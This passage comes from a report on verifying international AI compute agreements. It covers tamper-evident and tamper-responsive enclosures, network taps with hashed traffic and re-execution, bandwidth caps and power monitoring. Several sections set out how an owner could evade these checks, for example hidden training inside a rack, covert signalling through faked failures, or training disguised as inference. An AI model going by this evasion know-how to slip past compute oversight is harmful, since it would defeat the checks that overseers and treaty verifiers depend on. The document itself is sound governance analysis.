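Staat and colleagues tested a method that needs no mesh. They placed two antennas in a closed metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything inside, so a foreign object alters the received signal. The system stores a reference measurement, keeps taking new ones, and raises an alarm when a new one differs from the reference by more than a set threshold. To cancel out a tool's effect on the signal, an attacker would have to work out how the whole interior reflects radio waves, which Staat and colleagues consider practically infeasible.

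The researchers had found no reproducible simulation of such attacks in earlier work, so they built a robot to make their tests repeatable. It lowered metal needles through small holes drilled in the lid.

| | Empty metal box | Running Dell server |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 × 31 × 11 cm | 45 × 76 × 9 cm |
| Holes available to the needle | 416 | 170 of 636, because components blocked the rest |
| Main disturbances | Very few | Fans, changing temperature and computing load |
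| Reliable detection reported for | A 0.1 mm needle inserted 16 mm | A 1 mm needle inserted 40 mm, over 10 days |

The result from the running server matters more for AI, but it is much weaker. The needle was ten times as thick, and the 40 mm depth is nearly halfway down a case 9 cm high. Radio waves also reach some corners poorly, and an attacker might enter there, though designers can add antennas to cover those places. Staat and colleagues reason that a system able to detect a 0.3 mm needle would certainly detect an open lid, which seems right. However, Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metallic probes. A thin tool made of glass or plastic might disturb the waves less.

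Ten days is also a short test for equipment that has to run for years. Even if a sensor raised no false alarms in that time, it could still average as many as one every three or four days, since at that rate about 5% of ten-day periods would still pass without one. A data centre would want evidence from many servers over many months.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) aims to improve coverage and cope with moving fans by adding surfaces whose reflection of radio waves the system can change. It also considers an attacker who manipulates the radio signal to hide an intrusion. Changing the surfaces' settings should make this harder, because the attacker would presumably have to forge the right signal for each one.

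A large practical advantage of the radio method over a mesh is that staff can open the case, repair the server, close it and record a new reference. But the verifier would have to control the recording, because an owner who could do it alone could alter the server first and record the altered state as the reference.

### What the device does when the alarm sounds

Tamper-responsive devices usually erase their keys, which takes very little energy and protects whatever the keys encrypted. The accelerator can then no longer sign reports with its own key, but its arithmetic circuits still work. O'Gara and colleagues observe that protecting information is generally easier than destroying a function, because a device can delete information. To stop an overt adversary from using the accelerator, the response has to damage the chip or remove something it needs.

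| Response | What it does | Changes to the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing signing keys | Ends valid attestation; the chip can still compute | None, if a separate security chip holds the keys |
| Erasing a startup key or calibration data | Prevents the chip from starting or communicating properly | The chip has to depend on the erased data |
| Over-voltage | Capacitors discharge into critical parts and damage them permanently | Extra circuits on the board, but no change to the die |
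| Antifuses | High voltage makes thousands or millions of permanent connections that stop the chip from working | Deep changes to the chip's design |
| Reactive material | A small electrical pulse ignites a coating, and the heat destroys the circuits | A coating on the die; still experimental |

An antifuse is a gap that a high voltage turns into a permanent connection. Petrie and Aarne call antifuses highly effective because they can be spread throughout the chip, but no one could add them to an existing accelerator. Capacitors are the best option for existing machines. The reactive material is nanothermite, a mixture of tiny particles that burns very hot.

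The response also has to happen before the attacker can prevent it, and an obvious way to prevent it would be to cut the power. Staat and colleagues therefore treat any loss of power to the monitoring system as a loss of integrity. A device can also send the verifier a regular signal that all is well, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. An owner who stopped the signal from one device could blame a fault, but would find it hard to explain why a hundred devices had stopped signalling.

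The owner also worries that a rival might learn to trigger self-destruction remotely. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the detection and response circuits entirely separate from the guarantee processor, which receives updates and messages, so that no remote command could trigger them. Outside experts would need to inspect the finished hardware to confirm this separation.

### The price of a false alarm

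Even very reliable sensors will produce frequent false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose each enclosure has ten independent sensors, and each sensor raises a false alarm once in a hundred years. If any one sensor can trigger the response, each enclosure will have a false alarm every ten years on average. A fleet of 10,000 enclosures would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If the response destroyed the accelerator, the owner would lose about a tenth of the fleet every year even if nobody tampered with it.

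Requiring two sensors to agree before the device acts would make false alarms much rarer, but an attacker could then set off one sensor without triggering a response. Petrie and Aarne prefer a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, to avoid a single point of failure. This is sensible against a skilled intruder, but it makes the accuracy of each sensor far more important.

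A milder response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. After a false alarm, a device that erased only its signing keys would need an inspector to examine it and register new ones. A tamper-evident enclosure has no automatic response, so a misleading mark leads only to an investigation. This is a strong reason to reserve destruction for cases in which the verifier fears open defiance.

### Lessons from bank-grade security modules

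Tamper-responsive enclosures are already sold for hardware security modules, small computers that store the cryptographic keys of banks and cloud companies. The US standard FIPS 140 grades them at four levels. From level 3 up, a module must detect physical attacks and erase its critical secrets. Level 4 also requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature.

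Staat and colleagues describe two products that show how much levels 3 and 4 differ. Amazon's level 3 module has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that makes the module erase its secrets when someone tampers with it. IBM's 4767, a level 4 module on a plug-in card, has a mesh around its electronics and sensors for voltage and temperature. An intruder might avoid the switch in Amazon's module by drilling through the case, but the mesh in IBM's would guard every side.

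In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758. Staat and colleagues cite an analysis that found the 4758's physical security good, so the casing may not have been the weak point. Nobody outside the relevant agencies can say how long the current devices would withstand an attack by a state.

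Level 4 certification would be useful evidence that an accelerator's enclosure is secure, but the standard is designed for users such as banks, which want to keep their keys from an intruder and are content if the module erases them. The verifier of an AI agreement has to worry about the module's owner, who can take time to study several copies and may accept losing the keys if the accelerator still runs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the standard to cover side channels and the demands of high-performance hardware.

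### Letting out 1,200 watts

Cooling is the most obvious of those demands. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which must escape through the enclosure without leaving a way in for intruders. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and the fast links between chips as unsolved difficulties, because both have to pass through the enclosure.

One design places the wall between the face of the chip and its cooling plate. The wall must then be very thin and conduct heat well. A layer of thickness d, area A and thermal conductivity k, carrying P watts, adds a temperature difference of

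ΔT = P × d ÷ (k × A).

If the heat leaves through 16 square centimetres, a plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would add 375°C. Even a film a tenth as thick would add nearly 38°C. A copper sheet 0.1 mm thick would add only 0.2°C, but a mesh needs insulation between its tracks, so designers would need an insulator that conducts heat far better than plastic.

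The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure and carry the heat out through the wall. This is much easier with water than with air. Removing 1,200 watts with a coolant that warms by 10°C takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute, which a narrow pipe can carry, or about 100 litres of air a second, which requires large openings.

For liquid cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the pipes through the wall, with a protective layer that lets only the liquid pass. They also suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that transfers its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid crosses the boundary. For air cooling, they propose filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which would let air through but give an intruder no straight path for a tool. Radio sensing could detect changes in the foam's shape. These are all only proposals, and the closed liquid loop looks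 the most promising because it leaves the fewest holes. It also suits the NVL72 rack, which already needs liquid cooling.

### Chip, tray, rack or room

A larger enclosure is easier to build but riskier to rely on. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures of every size, from a single chip to an entire data centre.

| Enclosure around | What has to cross the wall | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
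| One chip | Heat, power and all traffic with other chips | Protection can start early in the supply chain | Difficult to cool, and specific to each chip |
| A tray of four GPUs | Coolant, power, NVLink and network cables | Can protect the host CPUs as well | Many fast connections through the wall |
| A rack of 72 GPUs | Coolant, power and network cables | NVLink stays inside, and racks have standard dimensions | Frequent repairs, and one break-in exposes 72 GPUs |
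| A room or building | Power, cooling, networks, staff and spare parts | Can use existing doors, locks and cameras | Many people have legitimate reasons to enter |

The enclosure's boundary also determines how much traffic needs encryption. With an enclosure around a single chip, the device would have to encrypt even its NVLink traffic, whereas only the much slower network traffic leaves an enclosure around a rack.

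To alter circuits inside a chip-sized enclosure, an attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and add microscopic connections. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such equipment is getting cheaper. A second enclosure around the tray or rack would make it difficult to get the equipment near the chip.

At the other extreme, the room itself can be the enclosure. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check the equipment thoroughly at the start, then monitor the entrances and other points that all hardware must pass. They would return at random times, when they suspected a violation, and when the owner wanted to change the hardware. This approach could start sooner than the other designs, but miniaturisation weakens it, since a visitor or even a small drone might bring in a tiny transmitter.

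### Repairs as cover for tampering

Data-centre staff open machines to repair them, and an owner could disguise tampering as maintenance. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model gives an idea of how often this might happen. According to Petrie and Aarne, the run used 16,000 H100s and suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If all 466 had been unexpected, that would make about 363 hardware events. For a 72-GPU rack, the annual number would be

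363 × (72 ÷ 16,000) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 11.

Some of the interruptions were planned, so the true figure is somewhat lower, roughly ten a year. At the same rate, a tray of four GPUs would have an event about every two years and a single GPU about every seven. These figures are rough because newer racks may be more or less reliable than Meta's servers.

Many of these events would not require anyone to open an enclosure. A restart clears some faults, and others occur in cables or switches outside the enclosure. In a study mentioned earlier, operators replaced only about 0.45% of their GPUs a year because of faults, which would be one GPU per rack about every three years. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs fills 139 racks, so it might need between one opening a week and four a day. An inspector could easily attend one a week, but four a day would require permanent staff at the site.

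Spare GPUs could remove the need to open the rack. If 0.45% of GPUs failed each year, a rack would lose an average of 1.3 in four years, and four spares would be enough in about 99% of racks. But if every hardware event like those reported for Llama 3 permanently disabled a GPU, the rack would lose about 44 of its 72, and no reasonable number of spares would be enough. Petrie and Aarne add that spares are simpler to use in an NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where a dead chip leaves a gap in a grid. They recommend further study of how often accelerators need maintenance. Operators must already have records that could largely answer this.

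Until better figures are available, a sealed tray seems a good compromise. Staff could replace a faulty tray without opening it or the new one, and the verifier could supervise repairs at a separate workshop.

### How many devices to inspect

Random inspection lets a verifier rely on tamper evidence without examining every device. If a company has altered 1% of its 10,000 individually enclosed accelerators, 300 reliable inspections have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, by the sampling formula given earlier.

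If each enclosure held a whole rack, the same 100 accelerators would fit in two of the 139 racks, and an inspector would have to examine 108 racks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two. That is fewer inspections than with smaller enclosures, but a much larger share of the site. Whether it saves work depends on how long it takes to check a rack.

Nuclear safeguards have long used seals and round-the-clock cameras for this kind of inspection, but Petrie and Aarne report that testers have defeated some older seals. If a skilled team left detectable marks on only one device in ten, 300 inspections would have a 26% chance of detecting the tampering, and the verifier would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. Adding a second, independent seal of the same quality would reduce that number to about 1,600. Combining modest protections can therefore be worthwhile, as long as no single technique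 defeats them all.

An owner might also try to report the altered devices as broken and remove them before an inspector reached them. At the replacement rate of 0.45%, a fleet of 10,000 would normally discard about 45 GPUs a year. Discarding another 100 would more than triple that number and should attract attention. The verifier would need to count the discarded hardware and examine some of it.

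As with back doors in guarantee processors, random inspection does little to protect the prover's own secrets, because a random sample would usually miss a single modified component. Harack and colleagues give the example of one that lets an outsider into a group of chips and exposes large amounts of unencrypted data.

### Whether evidence is enough for a treaty

The argument for tamper evidence in a treaty is that marks on the enclosures remain after a secret training run has ended, so inspectors can find them later. A state that secretly trains a large model has to alter many devices, keep them altered for weeks or months, and still look compliant at the next inspection. Ansari also favours tamper evidence as the standard.

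Tamper evidence is also easier for the prover to accept. Harack and colleagues argue that most such measures have no effect on the prover's security. The measures don't need a self-destruct mechanism that a rival might trigger, and a false alarm doesn't destroy a working accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take only 2 to 10 person-years, ideally followed by tests in which an outside team tries to defeat the adapted methods.

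Rival states have developed such equipment together before. Harack and colleagues recall that American and Soviet teams worked jointly on nuclear verification, and that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty depended on hardware that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet plant without learning too much about them. Work on that hardware began years before the two sides signed the treaty.

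The main objection is that evidence may arrive too late. If inspectors spread 300 visits evenly over a year, they make only about 25 a month. If a month-long training run uses 1% of the devices, those 25 visits have a 22% chance of finding an altered device before the run ends. The model will probably exist by the time anyone learns of the run, and its weights are easy to copy. The verifier could inspect more often, but tamper evidence mainly deters violations and cannot interrupt one.

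Tamper evidence also does not restrain a state that openly leaves the treaty, since all its accelerators will still work. Tamper-responsive enclosures would at least force that state to defeat each device or find a flaw common to all of them. But if states can already get into the best enclosures, as Petrie and Aarne believe, this would delay the state for an unknown time while introducing false alarms and the fear of sabotage. Tamper evidence seems the better choice between states that can respond to each other's withdrawal. Self-disabling hardware makes more sense for accelerators that might reach a terrorist group, which Petrie and colleagues describe as indifferent to punishment.

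## Verification from the network

Network-level verification uses equipment outside the accelerator to collect traffic between machines as evidence of what the chips have computed. An enclosure doesn't provide this evidence, even when it is intact. The basic tool is the network tap, which copies the traffic on a link so that another device can record or hash it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* notes that taps are already common. For example, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp trading traffic.

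An AI company is very unlikely to let a rival government read its customers' prompts, and neither side would trust the other's recording equipment. Cankaya's working paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, proposes a system intended to work despite both obstacles.

### From copied traffic to a verdict

If the company with 10,000 inference chips joins this system, the verifier can wait months after the evidence is collected before judging it.

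1. The company divides its machines into monitored units and puts a tap on every link between a unit and the outside. For inference, a unit could be a few hundred accelerators.
2. Each tap hashes the contents of passing packets in groups, without interpreting them, and sends the verifier only the signed hashes.
3. The company receives a copy of everything the tap sends. It recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
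4. The company keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest of which hashes cover which request, answer or file.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
6. The company enters the matching plaintext into a secure environment inside its own data centre, with the details needed to repeat the computation.
7. Computers there check the plaintext against the hashes. They then re-execute the declared work to see whether the model and inputs really produce the recorded output.
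8. They check the work against the rule, for instance that the model is on the approved list.
9. They compare their verdicts and release only a short result in an agreed format.

If the plaintext is missing or doesn't match its hash, the company fails the check. If re-execution gives a different output, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers' results differ from one another, the computers release nothing and the parties investigate.

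The verifier needs only a small sample of the company's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which gives a more detailed design for the tap, calculates that 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports 0.1% of its records.

Storage looks manageable too. The same paper assumes that a GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second, and that sending each one to a customer takes about 200 bytes of packaging. For 10,000 chips, that comes to

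10,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4 × 10^9 bytes a second,

or about 346 terabytes a day before compression. One H100 moves roughly 750 times as much to and from its own memory. Companies usually encrypt their outside traffic, so the paper places the tap just after the point where they decrypt it. If the internal traffic is encrypted as well, the tap hashes the ciphertext and the company stores the keys.

### Why no chip needs both sides' trust

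Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and Cankaya reports that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the MIRI system, each side therefore uses its own chips and checks what the other side's chips send.

The verifier supplies the device that hashes the traffic, so the company will suspect that it leaks secrets. An optical splitter gives the company the same signal the verifier receives. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. In case the device hides information in the timing or colour of its light, the company's own equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them on its own schedule. The verifier may then suspect the company of changing the hashes, so another splitter returns the retransmitted signal to the verifier's device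 for comparison.

The secure environment has at least three computing systems from separate supply chains: one that the company trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They all get the same inputs, and a result leaves the environment only if their outputs match. A single compromised system can't add secrets to the result, but it can block the result by deliberately producing a different output, and the missing result would convey one bit of information. The parties would therefore need to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

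Re-execution requires powerful accelerators, which are too complex for either party to trust fully. Each party can still use them by giving them the inputs and withholding the output the company claimed. Without the claimed output, a compromised accelerator can match it only by doing the calculation. A small, simple computer then compares the outputs.

### Why the building still needs guards

This arrangement works only if the taps cover every route out of the monitored machines. Cankaya assumes that the parties continuously monitor the taps' cables, the outer perimeter, who enters the data centre and which devices those people touch. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Inspectors would check the optical parts at random, much as they would check seals. Cankaya leaves open how to install and power the taps securely.

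The aim is to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit a second, because eliminating them is much harder. At that speed, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a thousand-word message would take less than a minute. The limit therefore protects well against a company removing a secretly trained model, but poorly against one getting a hidden model's answer to a short question.

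The secure environment needs stricter protection because the verifier's computers read the company's weights and its customers' data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But it may occupy only three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

### Why re-execution is hard

An honest company's output may not match when somebody repeats the calculation, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

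An accelerator splits each large sum among many circuits. The order in which it adds the partial sums depends on the chip type, the software, how the model is spread across chips, and how many requests the chip processes together (the batch size). Changing the order changes the rounding, so the results can differ slightly. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and every later word is then based on a different text.

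The verifier can allow for small differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites Rinberg and colleagues, who tested such a check on the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a cheater could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity for hidden data. *Fingerprinting* estimates that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

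Tolerance also leaves honest companies exposed to false alarms. If each of the 3,200 challenges had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, an honest company would have a 27% chance of at least one. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but that a cheat could exploit a verifier who always accepted malfunction as an excuse. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

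The more ambitious approach is to reproduce every bit, which requires the company to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it spread the model across chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, so the extra record is small. But if any of these details is missing or wrong, the company will fail the check even if it did the work honestly.

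| Work | What the researchers ran | What counts as a match | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinberg and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Output within a statistical tolerance | Less than 0.5% of capacity left for hidden data |
| Cankaya's emulator | Qwen3 4B | Every bit | A proof of concept, not yet optimised for speed |
| Verde | Language models on several Nvidia GPUs | Every bit | Identical results with a fixed order of operations and 32-bit arithmetic |
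| DeepSeek | Its V4 model | Every bit | Output that doesn't depend on the batch, reportedly with little slowdown |

DeepSeek's result is the most encouraging because it comes from a large model in commercial use. The emulator matters because it imitates the original chip's rounding in software, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware.

Training is harder to re-execute than inference because each step depends on a large stored state. With the common recipe described earlier, the weights, gradients and optimiser state of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 1.12 terabytes. Saving them at each of 100,000 steps would fill 112 petabytes. Saving them every thousand steps would take only 112 terabytes, but the verifier would have to repeat an average of 500 steps to reach the one being checked. If each step took 10 seconds on 2,048 chips, a rack of 72 similar chips would need about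 40 hours to repeat those 500 steps.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a secure environment. They are slow to generate, but random sampling reduces the number needed. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 such GPUs would generate 3,200 proofs in about seven hours. But frontier models are much larger, and nobody has yet built an efficient proof that also reproduces an accelerator's exact rounding.

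### Capping the bandwidth

A verifier who only wants to rule out large training runs could avoid recording and re-execution by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), Kulp and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as the "Fixed Set", a small set of tightly connected chips that the owner can't easily join to others. Each set can serve customers by itself, but training a large model across many sets would be extremely slow.

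Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each copy of the model has to send and receive 1.34 terabytes of gradients at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is about 270 gigabytes a second. For inference, they assume that a group of 72 GPUs handles at most 10,000 tokens a second per GPU, at two bytes per token:

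72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 × 10^6 bytes a second,

or 1.44 megabytes. Training needs nearly 190,000 times as much.

They tested the idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each and proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2 to 3 GB a second |
| Training with DiLoCo | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second |
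| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB a second |
| Text generation | About 10 KB a second |

The gap is wide, but the text model fitted on a single server, so its internal traffic never crossed the monitored link. For larger models, the limit would have to apply to traffic entering and leaving a group of dozens of GPUs. The proposed limit may also be too tight for ordinary services. If the 72 GPUs in the DeepSeek-R1 example sent their answers with 200 bytes of packaging per token, they would need 144 megabytes a second, about as much as the DiLoCo bursts. The company would have to send compact tokens across the capped link and add the packaging on the other side.

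A bandwidth limit also makes models slow to load. At 1 megabyte a second, 140 gigabytes of weights would take 39 hours to arrive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest letting weights through faster from a server that the verifier trusts, after it has confirmed that the model is allowed. This would also help enforce the list of approved models, which a bandwidth limit can't do alone because two models of similar size may produce the same amount of traffic.

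Counting the chips that work on each job is a weaker test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates its feasibility as low, because a state is effectively the only customer and can split one large job into many that look harmless. The same report considers links that allow data to flow only from the chips holding a model's early layers to those holding its later ones. These would prevent training, which has to send corrections back the other way. But such links would probably need custom equipment, and it is unclear how easily an owner could get around them.

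### Training that needs little communication

Bandwidth limits work only while training needs far more communication than inference, and researchers are steadily reducing that need. With DiLoCo, groups of chips train separately for many steps and only occasionally exchange their changes to the model's weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with an exchange every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run because the exchanges caused bursts of traffic far above the limit.

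A hard limit would also have slowed this run. Moving 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second takes about 28 hours, compared with 116 days for 10 terabytes. The delay grows with the size of the model. For DeepSeek-R1, an exchange of 1.34 terabytes would take 15.5 days, after 83 minutes of computing (500 steps of 10 seconds each). If the chips waited for each exchange to finish, training would take about 270 times as long.

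The small add-on described earlier has 1% as many parameters as the model, so each exchange would take only 3.7 hours. Training would take less than four times as long, which a state willing to wait might accept. Reinforcement learning could also stay within a limit, since it consists mostly of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave these for future work, although both cases matter a great deal now that developers use reinforcement learning heavily.

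Newer methods such as Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, may reduce communication further. The start-ups mentioned earlier that trained models over ordinary internet connections probably had much more bandwidth than the proposed limit of 8 megabits a second, so their success doesn't show that the limit has failed. Their success still suggests that any treaty limit would need regular review, and that a limit set for full training runs could miss important later improvements to an existing model.

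### What a tap misses

Neither a tap at the edge of a unit nor a bandwidth limit captures work that stays inside it. In a rack of 72 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of full speed, a hidden run could reach

72 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7 = 2.9 × 10^23 operations

in 116 days (10^7 seconds). This is close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that trained GPT-3. The same rack would need about 13 months to reach the treaty threshold of 10^24 operations. Newer chips are faster, and a unit of several hundred would need far less time.

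Taps on the links between accelerators would capture more of this work. But these links carry far more data, mostly intermediate numbers that mean little without the rest of the computation. Cankaya expects that a verifier could feasibly record only random samples of the light in them. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to show, from the data exchanged within a cluster, that the cluster ran only the declared workload.

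A company could also train a hidden model over time and keep its weights inside the data centre, where it could use them or hold them until the agreement ended. A tap at the edge would reveal the model only when the weights left. The training data could arrive disguised as customer requests, because the gateway does not restrict their content. To counter this, a verifier could periodically run the memory-filling test described earlier on all of a unit's memory and drives, which would overwrite a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a unit's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives. Regular wipes would make a long hidden run much harder, but they would also interrupt service to customers.

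Finally, a tap can't record traffic on an undeclared link. An extra cable or radio transmitter would bypass the system, as would a staff member carrying data on a portable drive.

### Power meters and site inspection

Power meters could show whether chips are working when the company has declared them idle. Baker and colleagues would also use them to account for the data centre's total resources, as described earlier. Re-executed samples would support the estimate of how much power the declared work should have used. The meters can be accurate enough, but predicting the power use of a real workload is much harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem.

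The classifiers described earlier recognised AI training or distinguished it from inference with 95% to 98% accuracy, using electrical readings and other telemetry. Even at that accuracy, rare violations would be hard to identify. If a classifier is right 97% of the time about both compliant and violating chips, and 100 of the company's 10,000 chips are training a forbidden model, it would flag 97 violating chips and 297 compliant ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be in violation. Repeated readings would help if the errors were random, but an unusual permitted workload might trigger the same error every time.

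Since nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion, power readings seem most useful for corroborating other evidence. A company could make its training look like inference on a power meter, but it would also have to declare enough work to explain the electricity used, and re-running that work would have to give matching results.

Site inspection addresses the undeclared links. Inspectors can compare the cables with the agreed plan, look for transmitters and control which storage devices leave the building. They can also confirm that every machine inside the monitored unit is connected only through a tap. Cankaya wants the cabling watched continuously because data could leave through an illicit cable before an inspection finds it.

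### Prototypes and trials

Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical tap prototypes by Ulyssean in 2025 and the engineering company Amodo Design in 2026. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives the most detailed results. It tested whether ordinary equipment can hash traffic fast enough to keep up with a link of 400 gigabits a second. A server with a 32-core AMD processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were 512 bytes or smaller. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

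This is promising for taps at the edge. The company's 10,000 chips would send customers about 32 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of one such link, although inference traffic consists mostly of small packets. Taps between accelerators would have to handle far more traffic. Together, the network cards of a 72-GPU Rubin rack can carry 115 terabits a second, and hashing all of it would take 288 of these servers. Amodo Design plans to study chips with custom circuits, which could be much smaller than the servers.

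The choice of hash function needs more work as well. The fastest functions in the test, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. In the MIRI system the company has to recompute the hashes, so it would need the key, and neither function is designed to stop someone who has the key from finding different data with the same hash. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes long. A treaty tap would therefore probably need faster hardware than these results suggest, or a scheme that hashes many packets together.

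Bandwidth limits have reached a similar stage. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has built a limiter for individual server trays, using programmable network cards. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own monitor runs as software on the prover's machines, and they call it trivially easy to fool. It also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so an alarm based on single readings could miss short bursts. A hard limit in separate hardware would avoid both problems.

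No one has yet built the complete gateway described in *Fingerprinting*. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,600 the speed of a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre, but other researchers have built devices that clean up network traffic at full speed. A small demonstration would need only an inference server, a gateway and a verification server, and *Fingerprinting* estimates that it would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya reports growing interest in building such demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

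## On-chip and network-level verification compared

A small trial of network taps could begin with off-the-shelf parts, while most on-chip methods need new hardware. But a verifier also has to consider what each method observes, whose hardware the two sides would have to trust, and whether the method can stop a forbidden run or only record it.

| | TEE | Guarantee processor | Memory monitor | Enclosure | Network taps |
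|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Software loaded at startup, and whatever that software logs | Data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator | Weights, working data and patterns of access | Physical intrusion, but not computing | Traffic on the tapped links |
| Hardware the verifier has to trust | The manufacturer's CPU and GPU | The guarantee processor and its connection to the accelerator | The base die, chiplet or firmware that does the monitoring | Seals and sensors | Its own taps and computers, and optical parts that both sides can inspect |
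| Secrets at risk | Few in the report; a back door could expose everything on the chip | Few in the verdict; a back door could expose all the data it reads | Potentially every weight and prompt | Few, if the sensors cannot pick up the workload | Sampled records, which the verifier's computers read inside a secure environment |
| Does it fit existing chips? | Only those that already have the feature | Partly, through the network card or management module | Only through firmware or reads over PCIe | Yes, around a tray, rack or room | Yes |
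| Can it block use? | Only if the chip refuses to run unapproved software | Yes, with an interlock | No, the main proposals only record | Only after a break-in, if it is tamper-responsive | No, although a separate bandwidth limit can |
| What exists | Commercial products | A prototype that measures power from outside | No known monitor for this purpose | Bank-grade modules and a laboratory test on one server | Taps at stock exchanges and hashing tests, but no complete gateway |

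The labels "on-chip" and "off-chip" fit these methods only loosely. Baker and colleagues class both guarantee processors and network taps as off-chip devices, although one version of the guarantee processor would be part of the accelerator's die. The methods divide more clearly by whether the two sides have to trust the same digital chip. TEEs, memory monitors and most guarantee processors require this trust, while Cankaya's network system requires guards and inspectors instead.

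### A hidden 1% of a large site

Suppose the company with 10,000 inference chips secretly uses 1% of its computing for training. TEE reports would not reveal this if the training ran in a second virtual machine, or on chips that left confidential mode between reports. An enclosure alone would not reveal it either, since the company can run a different program without opening the enclosure.

A guarantee processor on every accelerator would probably work best, because hidden work would have to pass through it too. Memory snapshots should also expose the run, but they would require a few hundred inspections.

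Network taps are weaker against hidden computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design that doesn't directly prevent it but makes the results hard to get out. The company could still send short messages by faking hardware failures and choosing where each answer breaks off. Going by the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If an answer can break off after any of 8,000 tokens, each failure carries at most 13 bits, so the cluster could send about 1,250 bits a day. The company's 10,000 chips could send about 62 bits a day, or eight letters. That is far too little to remove a model, but enough to get yes-or-no answers from one that stays inside. To detect the hidden computing itself, the verifier would have to account for the site's resources to within 1%.

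### A training run inside one rack

Taps at the edge of a rack miss a training run that stays inside it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests tapping the storage network as well, to record which datasets and models the machines load and when they save their progress. To avoid those taps, a company would have to keep the whole run in the rack's own memory and drives.

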